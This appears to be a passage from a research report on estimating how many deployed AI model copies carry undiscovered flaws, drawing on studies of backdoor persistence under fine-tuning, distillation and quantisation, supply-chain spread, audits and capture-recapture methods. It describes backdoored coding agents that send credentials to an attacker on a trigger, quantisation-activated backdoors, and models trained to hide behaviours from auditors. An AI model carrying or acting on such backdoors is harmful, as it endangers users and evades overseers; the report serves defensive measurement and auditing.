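*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how uneven real deployments are. It reports a year of daily internet scans for exposed servers running Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. By January 2026, about 6,400 servers a day, roughly 40% of those found, had the same very small model, SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters. The paper's shares for the most common models over the whole year imply an effective number of 40 to 70 models, and its shares for model families imply an effective number below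 four. Family labels probably reflect common design more than common ancestry, so the true number of independent sources of flaws should lie between these figures.

### Versions that share an ancestor

The example also assumed that the 20 versions are independent. Suppose instead that they descend from four ancestors, five from each, and that each ancestor has a 5% chance of a backdoor that all its descendants inherit. With copies spread evenly across versions, the expected number of flawed copies is still 50,000, but the chance that none are flawed rises from 36% to 81%, and any flaw now affects at least 250,000 copies.

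If each descendant has only a 50% chance of keeping its ancestor's backdoor, the expected number halves to 25,000, but the chance that at least one version is flawed falls only from 18.5% to 18.0%. This is because a flawed ancestor with five descendants will nearly always pass the backdoor to at least one of them.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied how flawed models spread in practice by searching for uses of each of the 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's Insights DB, a security database, had flagged by January 2026.

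| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22%) | 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned descendants on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Web applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

These flaws are already known, since the platform displays the database's warnings, but the study still shows how unevenly use is spread across one population of flawed versions. More than three quarters of the flagged models appeared in no public code, while a single sentiment classifier appeared in 449 repositories and 82 web applications and had 24 fine-tuned descendants. The most frequently mentioned model was one that Hugging Face uses for automated tests, so even a high count may not indicate much danger to users.

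Most of the flagged models are probably not attacks. The database had covered 1.4 million repositories by April 2025, so it had flagged up to 1.2% of them, roughly 25 times the rate of malicious models that Ali and Case confirmed. Nguyen and co-authors also counted mentions of a model's name in code, which does not prove that anyone runs the model. But they could not see private code or names that a program assembles while running, and they describe their figures as a likely lower bound on exposure.

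They did check how programs would load some of the models. Of 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its flaw, 553 lacked the safeguard that would have stopped it. In 272 of these the loading function had no such safeguard, and in 261 the developer had left an available safeguard off.

Of the 419 derived models, 43 (10%) were themselves flagged, at least eight times the rate in the database as a whole. The more likely explanation is that their makers often save in the same unsafe format as the original, not that the models inherited harmful code. Fine-tuning normally writes a new file, which would leave the original's code behind, although that code would already have run on the computer of whoever loaded the original. Only four of the sentiment classifier's 24 descendants had moved to the weights-only SafeTensors format. Most of the 24 had not been scanned, so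 10% may be too low.

### Whether a backdoor survives a change of weights

A backdoor is in a model's weights, so whether a copy inherits it depends on how the copy's maker changes them, usually by fine-tuning, distillation or quantisation.

Fine-tuning usually weakens a backdoor without removing it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three models that act as programming agents, so that a particular comment in the code made the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary programming tasks, as an unsuspecting developer would. The trigger worked in all 100 test cases before fine-tuning, and in 8, 20 and 7 of them afterwards, depending on the model. After reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for solving practice tasks, it worked in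 7, 20 and 8.

Whether these three descendants count as flawed depends on the threshold, as it does for jailbreaks that work only occasionally. All three are flawed if the trigger has to work at least 5% of the time, but none are if it has to work at least half the time. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports a smaller loss, with typical backdoors losing 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning.

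Even fine-tuning meant to remove a backdoor has mixed results. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments on one model with 8 billion parameters. The defender does not know the original trigger, so they plant a second backdoor in the hope of overwriting the first. This erased the original about 56% of the time. About a third of the remaining backdoors worked as before. Most of the others still worked partly, or the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's harmless or harmful test action instead. Training the model to ignore the second backdoor then removed nearly all the remaining backdoors. When the model had up to four original backdoors, overwriting erased only about 36% of them, so flaws may last longer when a model has several.

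In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier kinds of backdoor mostly did not pass to students, although an attacker can build one that does. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested a case less favourable to the developer, in which 5% of the distillation prompts contained the trigger. The students gave the attacker's chosen response to the trigger between 16% and 97% of the time, depending on the model family and the trigger's position in the prompt.

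Some of those students had not inherited the backdoor from their teacher. Sumit and colleagues also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers and 150 poisoned examples. In two of the three families, these students learned the backdoor almost as well as the students with a teacher when the trigger came at the end of the prompt. If their makers used the same data, two versions can therefore share a backdoor without one descending from the other, and a family tree of models would not show the connection.

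A flaw can also change as it passes from teacher to student. One group of teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in a prompt, while their students responded only when it came at the end. An auditor who tried the trigger only in other positions could therefore pass a flawed student as clean.

Inspecting the training data may not reveal an inherited flaw either. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), teacher models trained on the questions of a science test improved their students' scores on it, even when the students learned only from number sequences the teachers had written. The paper concludes that different properties of a teacher survive different kinds of distillation, so a single inheritance rate for "distilled models" would be misleading.

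Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 32, so that a model needs less memory. Studies conflict on whether backdoors survive it. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) found that backdoors in image classifiers still worked more than 99% of the time at 8 bits and more than 90% at 4 bits. The five detection methods it tested caught only 20% of cases at full precision and none at 8 bits. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that simulated rounding to 4 bits left no working backdoor in any language model tested. However, only three of those models had a backdoor that demonstrably worked beforehand, and the paper warns that its rounding differs from the methods people use in practice and does not prove removal.

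Quantisation can also make a flaw appear. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors, in models of about a billion parameters, that become active only after certain kinds of quantisation. The backdoor would then be active in the quantised copy but not in the full-precision model. A quantised file has different weights, so it is a separate version under the definition used here. The rule that all copies share a flaw or none do therefore applies to copies of the same file, not to everything sold or shared under one name.

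*One Leak Away* (2025) found that fine-tuned models also inherit jailbreak weaknesses from the model they started from, so an attacker who can study a public model can prepare attacks on private models fine-tuned from it.

Once someone finds a flaw in a parent model, the next step is to list its descendants. Hugging Face has a label for a model's parent, but uploaders may leave it out. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that needs only the models' answers. It gives two models the same random prompts to continue and checks whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. On more than 600 models, the test identified 80% to 90% of true descendants, and 90% to 95% of its matches were correct. At those rates, it would find 80 to 90 of a parent's 100 descendants and wrongly name 4 to 10 other models. The test assumes that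 nobody is trying to disguise a model's origin.

### What the figures on deployment measure

Estimating the number of flawed copies from the share of flawed versions also requires knowing how many copies of each version exist. Nobody appears to publish this, and the available figures measure other things.

*Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports a month of download counts collected from Hugging Face in May 2025. Derived models accounted for 83 million (38%) of the 220 million downloads of text-generation models. One person's quantised copy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had 304,000 downloads that month, nearly as many as the original's 316,000. Counting all 620,000 as downloads of one version would miss that someone other than Microsoft controlled the files in about half of them.

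A company may download a model once and run it on a thousand servers, while an automated test may download the same file every night and never serve a user. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal download records, which remove duplicates, and describes the public counts as less precise. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open-model use, relies mainly on cumulative downloads, which don't fall when operators delete their copies. If downloads are treated as arrivals, Little's law implies that the number of copies also depends on how long people keep them.

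*Users.* OpenAI reportedly had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The number of running processes needed to serve them depends on how long each user keeps a model busy and how many conversations a process handles at once. If the average user occupies a model for one minute a week and each process handles 150 conversations, about 800 processes are enough on average. At ten minutes a week and 25 conversations per process, about 48,000 are needed. The figures for minutes and conversations are invented, but modest changes in them produce a sixtyfold difference. Users are also spread over several versions in proportions that outsiders cannot see.

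Anthropic reportedly ran about 30,000 agents at the same time on one internal platform. An agent is a task in progress, and many agents can send requests to the same running process. An agent waiting for a program to finish may not be using a model at all. All 30,000 agents might also depend on only one or two model versions.

*Internet scans.* Xu and colleagues come closest to counting deployed copies, because they looked for installations that outsiders can reach. They found 10,473 exposed Ollama servers on the first day of scanning, in February 2025, and 16,059 on the last day, a year later. Servers listed an average of about four models, so the exposed servers probably held around 60,000 models on the last day.

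Over the whole year, 152,137 different addresses appeared, or about 420 new ones per day. Each was active for 32 days on average, which gives an average of about 13,250 servers per day. The median was only five days, and using it instead of the mean would underestimate the daily average at about 2,100. An address is also not always a separate machine, since a home internet connection can change its address and several machines can share one.

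The scan covers one program and only those servers whose owners left them open to the internet, so it misses protected installations and all hosted models. It gives a useful lower bound for one kind of deployment, but scaling it up to a worldwide estimate would require knowing what fraction of installations are exposed.

### When to count exposure instead of copies

Even a perfect count of copies may answer the wrong question. In this invented example, three versions of a model serve very different purposes:

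| Version | Copies | Requests per copy per day | Share of copies | Share of requests | Share of requests that can change company files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby projects | 900 | 10 | 90% | 1% | 0% |
| Customer service | 90 | 10,000 | 9% | 97% | 0% |
| Programming agent | 10 | 2,000 | 1% | 2% | 100% |

A backdoor in the hobby version affects 90% of copies but very few people's requests. One in the programming agent affects only 1% of copies, but an attacker who triggers it can alter a company's software. How much weight each version should get depends on the purpose of the estimate.

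The number of copies is the right basis for estimating the work of repairing open-weight models, because each operator has to repair its own. For hosted models, the number of versions is a better guide.

Requests are a better weight for flaws that ordinary use can trigger, such as poisoning that changes a model's answers on certain subjects, because each request is a chance for a user to get a wrong answer. *The ATOM Report* uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, to report how many tokens the ten most-used open models process each month. These figures cover only OpenRouter's customers, who may use different models from everyone else.

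For a backdoor with a secret trigger, total traffic matters less than whether an attacker can get the trigger into the model's input and what the model can do next. The agents that Zhan and colleagues tested can run commands, and they read code that other people may have written, so an attacker does not need an account on the system to reach them. A chatbot that has no tools and reads only its own user's messages is much less useful to an attacker, however many copies are running. An estimator could report separately how many copies both read outside material and have tools.

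Jailbreaks need a different approach because the attacker chooses which copy to use. One hosted copy that is open to the public is as useful to an attacker as a thousand identical ones. If only one of ten available versions answers a dangerous request, 10% of versions are flawed, but anyone who tries all ten gets the answer. The useful quantity is therefore the effort needed to break the weakest version that attackers can reach, and that version's share of copies or requests hardly matters.

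The download count is one of the better available measures of how many victims a malicious model file has, because each download may lead to at least one load, though it is a poor measure of running copies. It still overstates the number of victims if many downloads come from scanners and test machines, and understates it if one downloaded file is copied to many machines.

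## Data that would test an estimate

An estimate built from an introduction rate, a duration and a number of copies can be wrong by a factor of ten without anyone noticing, because the flaws are undiscovered. Researchers could check it by auditing a random sample of models, planting flaws to learn how many a search misses, searching the same model twice, or waiting to see which flaws come to light. Each method needs records that mostly do not exist yet.

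### A random audit of versions

An audit measures prevalence directly, without the steady-state formula. The auditors list the versions in use, draw some at random and test each for a stated kind of flaw. To estimate the share of copies that are flawed, rather than the share of versions, they draw each version with probability proportional to its number of copies.

When one version is very popular, auditors should always test it and draw their sample from the other versions. Suppose the leading version has 60% of all copies and thousands of others share the remaining 40%. If 300 draws from the others turn up no flaws, the zero-found bound of 3 / n implies that at most 1% of the copies in that group are flawed, which is 0.4% of all copies. If the leading version had a 5% chance of containing a backdoor before testing and the test catches half of all backdoors, a clean result lowers that chance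 only to 2.6%. A clean result from a more sensitive test would lower it further, but testing more of the small versions would not.

The main requirement is the testers' time. If experts spend 20 hours searching each version, 300 versions would take 6,000 hours, or three to four years of work for one person.

An audit needs a complete list of deployed versions, and nobody has one. Scans find only servers open to the internet, and only developers know which hosted versions are running and how many copies each has. An audit for jailbreaks also needs test requests that resemble those real users send. *SCARCE* (2026), which estimates jailbreak rates across a whole fleet of deployed models, could not meet this requirement. The public collection JailbreakBench has only about 200 distinct harmful behaviours, and even about 2,000 with added variants were too few to represent real use. *SCARCE* therefore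 treats the share of hostile requests as an adjustable number, so its estimate for the fleet depends on the value chosen.

### Planted flaws

Correcting an audit for missed flaws requires knowing the test's sensitivity, the share of flaws it finds. To measure it, one team puts flaws into some test models, and another team searches for them without knowing which models have flaws or what kind they are. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the same practice in ordinary software, where a company adds flaws to its code to see how many its testers find.

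The largest AI example is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which consists of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and then trained not to admit it. Searching for these behaviours is similar to searching for backdoors, although they have no secret trigger. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times and made ten guesses each time. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, a second AI model that wrote many varied prompts for the target to continue.

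Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the hidden behaviour and how the model was trained. Using chat alone, the agent identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. With the best tool, it succeeded in up to 86.6% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and much less often on models that had learned from example conversations. If an audit of real models confirmed ten flaws, dividing by a success rate of 86.6%, 58.0% or 35.5% would give an estimated total of about 12, 17 or 28.

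Even the 35.5% may overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit. The agent received credit if any of its ten guesses was right, but an auditor would need further tests to know which guess to believe. The design is also hard to repeat, because each set of tools required 896 runs and the makers have to plant something new once searchers know what is in a test model.

A test can also use known real flaws instead of planted ones. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, collected 265 past changes that had each introduced a vulnerability into programs such as Firefox. They gave eight AI models each change without a description of the flaw, and the models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained it wrongly. If that share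 held for a model that found 60% of the flaws, counting those reports as successes would raise its apparent sensitivity to 87%.

All 265 flaws were eventually found, so the models would probably do worse on flaws that nobody has found. The method can't yet be used for backdoors in AI models, because there is no collection of confirmed real cases.

### Two independent searches

Two teams search the same version without sharing results. The first finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 6 are the same. The first team therefore found 6 of the second team's 30 flaws, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all the flaws, its 40 are a fifth of the total:

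total = 40 × 30 / 6 = 200

Together the teams found 64 different flaws, so an estimated 136 remain. Biologists use this calculation, called the Lincoln index, to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many they catch again. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposed it for software vulnerabilities and recommended a slightly different formula, which here gives a total of (41 × 31 / 7) − 1, or about 181 flaws. This version also works when the two searches find no flaws in common, which would make the simpler formula divide by zero.

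An overlap of 6 out of 30 gives only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 8% to 39%, so the total could be from about 100 to 520.

The index assumes that the set of flaws stays the same between searches. *Vulnerability Forecasting* warns that in software the estimate may have little value if developers are changing the code quickly. The weights of a model version never change, so AI models meet this condition better than most software. A developer would still have to keep a hosted model's filters fixed until both searches finish.

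The index also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose a model has 40 easy flaws, each of which a team has a 50% chance of finding, and 400 hard ones, each with a 5% chance:

| | Actual number | Found by each team | Found by both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 40 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Hard flaws | 400 | 20 | 1 | 400 |
| All flaws together | 440 | 40 | 11 | 145 |

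Both teams find many of the same easy flaws, so the overlap is large and the estimate is only a third of the true number. In general, if a and b are each flaw's chances of discovery by the two teams, the estimate equals the true number multiplied by

(mean of a × mean of b) / mean of (a × b)

This is below 1 whenever flaws that are easy for one team to find tend to be easy for the other. Estimating the easy and hard flaws separately gives the right answer, but somebody has to sort the flaws into groups, and each group needs enough flaws that both teams found. If the teams had two hard flaws in common instead of one, the estimate for that group would drop from 400 to 200.

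There is good evidence that searchers tend to find the same flaws. Yang and colleagues tested eight models on 265 flaws. The best four each found about three quarters of them, and the other four each found at least 32.5%. If their misses had been independent, fewer than one flaw would have escaped all eight, but 23 did. People who test AI models behave similarly. *STAR* (2024) notes that red-teamers given an open-ended task may drift towards familiar or easily exploited flaws, and that rewards for easily identified harms can make this worse.

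The estimate can also be too high. If one team tests only in English and the other only in Chinese, they may find few of the same flaws, and the small overlap will make the formula overestimate how many remain.

The index is almost useless when searches find very little. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) had three AI models try to rediscover six known software bugs, with three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. If the bug Claude found was among GPT-5.5's three, the index gives a total of three, half the true number. If it was not, the simple formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

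### More searchers and unseen species

Geer suggested hiring three or more independent testing teams. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001), Briand, El-Emam and colleagues measured how much this helps. They combined the results of two to six inspectors on documents with a known number of planted defects. Most estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was satisfactory. With three, the best method's estimate was typically 27% too low, and another method's worst estimate was fifteen times the true number.

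Briand and colleagues prefer the jackknife, a method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Its simplest form takes the number of different flaws found and adds (k − 1) / k times the number that only one of the k searchers found. If four teams find 64 different flaws, and 40 of those were found by only one team, the estimate is 64 + 40 × 3/4 = 94. They also cite an earlier study in which inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found. The median error of those guesses was zero, so it may be worth asking red-teamers for the same guess.

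A single automated search can provide a related estimate. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as a survey of species, in which each test input is an observation and each kind of bug is a species. A search that has found many species only once has probably missed others. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the Good-Turing formula estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of inputs.

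Suppose 1,000 automated attacks on a model succeed, and 12 of the methods used succeed exactly once and 6 exactly twice. The next successful attack then has about a 1.2% chance of revealing a new method. Another formula, Chao's lower bound, squares the first count and divides it by twice the second, which gives an estimate of at least 144 / 12 = 12 unseen methods. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies this family of estimates to machine learning and notes that researchers have seldom connected them to deployment risks. The main difficulty with these estimates is deciding what counts as one species, which for jailbreaks means deciding where one method ends and the next begins.

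These methods are old, but there are few reports of their use outside research. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most of the software studies evaluated the methods and that the field lacked experience of applying them. In 2015 Geer knew of nobody who had used them on undiscovered vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* explains the two-search method for security bugs but uses only made-up figures. Nobody seems to have published a two-search estimate for an AI model.

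Some testers reject the idea altogether. DevelopSense, a software-testing blog, argues that testers find problems in clusters as they learn about a product, and that an index built for counting typing errors ignores how much problems differ in importance. The first objection is a good reason to distrust any single figure, but a two-search estimate is usually too low, so it is still useful as a rough minimum.

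### A backtest

In a backtest, the estimator publishes a figure for a particular date, then counts the flaws discovered later that were already present on that date. This is inexpensive but takes years.

Only some of the flaws will be found in the first few years. Suppose the estimate is 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and flaws take four years to find on average, as they do in open-source code. If the chance of discovery is the same each month, about 221 should be found within one year and 528 within three. Whoever makes the estimate should publish these expected numbers with it, because otherwise almost any result could seem to confirm it.

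A backtest is better at exposing low estimates than high ones because later disclosures set only a minimum for the true number. Rescorla noted a similar limit in his own study of vulnerabilities, which could not detect any that outlasted the study period. The minimum is lowest for recent dates, where McQueen and colleagues' simulation also undercounted. If 1,100 flaws from the chosen date have since been disclosed, an estimate of 1,000 was too low. If only 50 are disclosed in the first year, the estimate may have been too high, but people may also have searched less than expected, or operators may have retired the versions before the flaws were found.

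A change in search effort distorts a backtest just as it distorts a discovery count. If researchers doubled their effort just after the chosen date, about 393 of the 1,000 flaws would appear in the first year instead of 221. Someone unaware of the change would estimate that there had been nearly 1,800 flaws.

Outsiders cannot test a version of a hosted model after its developer withdraws it. Cattell and colleagues write that once the developer has fixed a problem, nobody outside can reproduce it. Developers could solve this by keeping retired versions available to auditors. Open-weight versions stay available as long as somebody keeps the files.

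### The fields a record needs

To check an estimate in these ways, a researcher would need the following information about each flaw:

| Field | Use in an estimate | Who has it for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Version affected | Links the flaw to copies | Public for open-weight models, often private for hosted ones |
| Date introduced | Starts the duration | The version's release date is usually public, but perhaps only the attacker knows when the tampering happened |
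| Date first found | Separates flaws known to nobody from secret ones | The finder |
| Date reported | Ends the time the flaw is undiscovered | The finder and developer, and the public on some bounty platforms |
| Date fixed | Ends the time the flaw is known but unfixed | The developer, who sometimes publishes it |
| Date copies were updated | Ends the time each copy is flawed | The developer for hosted models, and scattered operators for open-weight ones |
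| Number of copies | Converts versions to copies | The developer for hosted models, and nobody for open-weight ones |
| Search effort | Shows what a discovery count means | Testers and developers in part, but nobody for most unsuccessful searches by outsiders |

Researchers can sometimes work out later when a flaw was introduced. Yang and colleagues traced each software flaw back to the change that seemed to have caused it. Because automatic tracing is unreliable, they then checked most cases by running the same attack on the code before the change, after the change and after the repair, and confirming that it worked only on the second version. For a backdoor with a known trigger, an auditor could test the trigger on successive versions of a model to find the first in which it works.

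Hours alone are not enough to measure search effort. A record should also include at least the number of attempts, the testers' skill and tools, what they counted as a success, and the searches that found nothing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when the success rates of red-team attacks can be used to measure a system's safety.

### What existing sources record

The CVE system records some of this data for ordinary software. Cattell and colleagues describe a full entry in the US database as one that identifies the affected product, the type of weakness and its severity. Records can also include who found the flaw, but Mosk found that only 4.0% of 176,384 entries published from January 2024 to October 2026 explicitly credit the maker's own staff. The share rises to about 15% when he includes cases where he could infer this. An analyst who relied on the explicit label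 would miss most of the flaws that developers seem to find themselves.

Few CVE entries concern AI models. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025. About 1.05%, or 1,340 entries, concerned ordinary software flaws in the AI supply chain, and 0.52%, or about 670, concerned attacks on the models themselves. Sorting mistakes can easily distort counts this small. If the agents wrongly put one in 200 unrelated entries into the second group, nearly all of the 670 could be errors. Cattell and colleagues say that CVE entries for hosted services are rare, so CVE data covers few flaws in the most widely used AI models.

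Reports to the bug bounty platform huntr contain more dates, including when finders reported each flaw and when the platform disclosed it. Ayala and Garcia collected 6,427 of these reports in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*. Maintainers or the platform took 85.7 days on average to review reports about AI projects. Developers had not fixed 49.5% of the AI flaws that had a severity rating, compared with 0.3% of flaws in other projects. Of the AI flaws with a CVE identifier, 44.4% were missing from the US database, so an analyst using only that database would undercount them. These flaws are in the software that trains and runs models, not in the weights.

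Bieringer and colleagues compared nine databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities as of June 2025. The databases held from 31 to more than 4,500 entries, and five relied on public sources such as research papers and news reports. Most cover harm of all kinds, so they omit flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed a common 29-field format for reporting AI incidents. According to Bieringer and colleagues, none of the fields covers attackers or their ability to exploit a weakness.

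Legal reporting duties have the same limitation. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it defines these by the harm they cause, not the security flaw behind them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. It defines these mainly as incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a backdoor that nobody has used would generally not qualify. Outsiders cannot obtain the reports through the state's public records law.

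Some proposals would come closer to providing the data needed to test an estimate. Cattell and colleagues want developers to document what each model is for, so that a reporter can show that a behaviour is a flaw. They also want an independent panel to settle disputes. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes AI entries modelled on CVE records. Its sample entry lists Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services as the affected products, but an estimator would need the version of the weights.

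Developers sometimes publish how much effort they spent searching for flaws, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public channel for disclosing vulnerabilities and 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

### Reasons to publish and to withhold

Software companies usually keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, then publish it so that users know to install the fix. Musser and colleagues report that participants at their workshop discussed at length whether this works for AI, where some flaws may never have a fix. Publishing such a flaw helps attackers immediately, but waiting for a fix could mean keeping the flaw secret forever.

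Developers also have commercial reasons not to disclose flaws. Bieringer and colleagues explain that showing others how to reproduce an AI flaw can require revealing the model or its training data, which companies protect as intellectual property. Some workshop participants thought that AI vulnerabilities attract more attention than ordinary ones, and that companies may therefore prefer not to look for them. Keeping good records can also increase a company's legal risk. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that a flaw the company has recorded and then released has a different legal status from one that nobody noticed, although users face the same danger.

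One reason to publish flaws is that operators cannot repair a downloaded model if nobody tells them about the flaw. Cattell and colleagues argue that companies cannot find every flaw themselves and benefit from outside reports. They also argue that an agreed process shows that reporters acted in good faith and helps them avoid legal trouble.

Researchers could make an estimate from the number of flaws found, reported and fixed each month and the hours spent searching, none of which would reveal a working attack. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) uses a similar compromise for software flaws that are not yet public. It publishes counts under anonymous labels and restricts access to the code and attack logs, which makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the experiments.

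Anonymous counts would be enough for a simple backtest but not for the two-search method, which requires someone to compare both teams' findings and decide which match. Bieringer and colleagues propose an independent body to oversee reports of AI security incidents. Such a body could also compare the findings confidentially and publish only the three numbers the formula needs.
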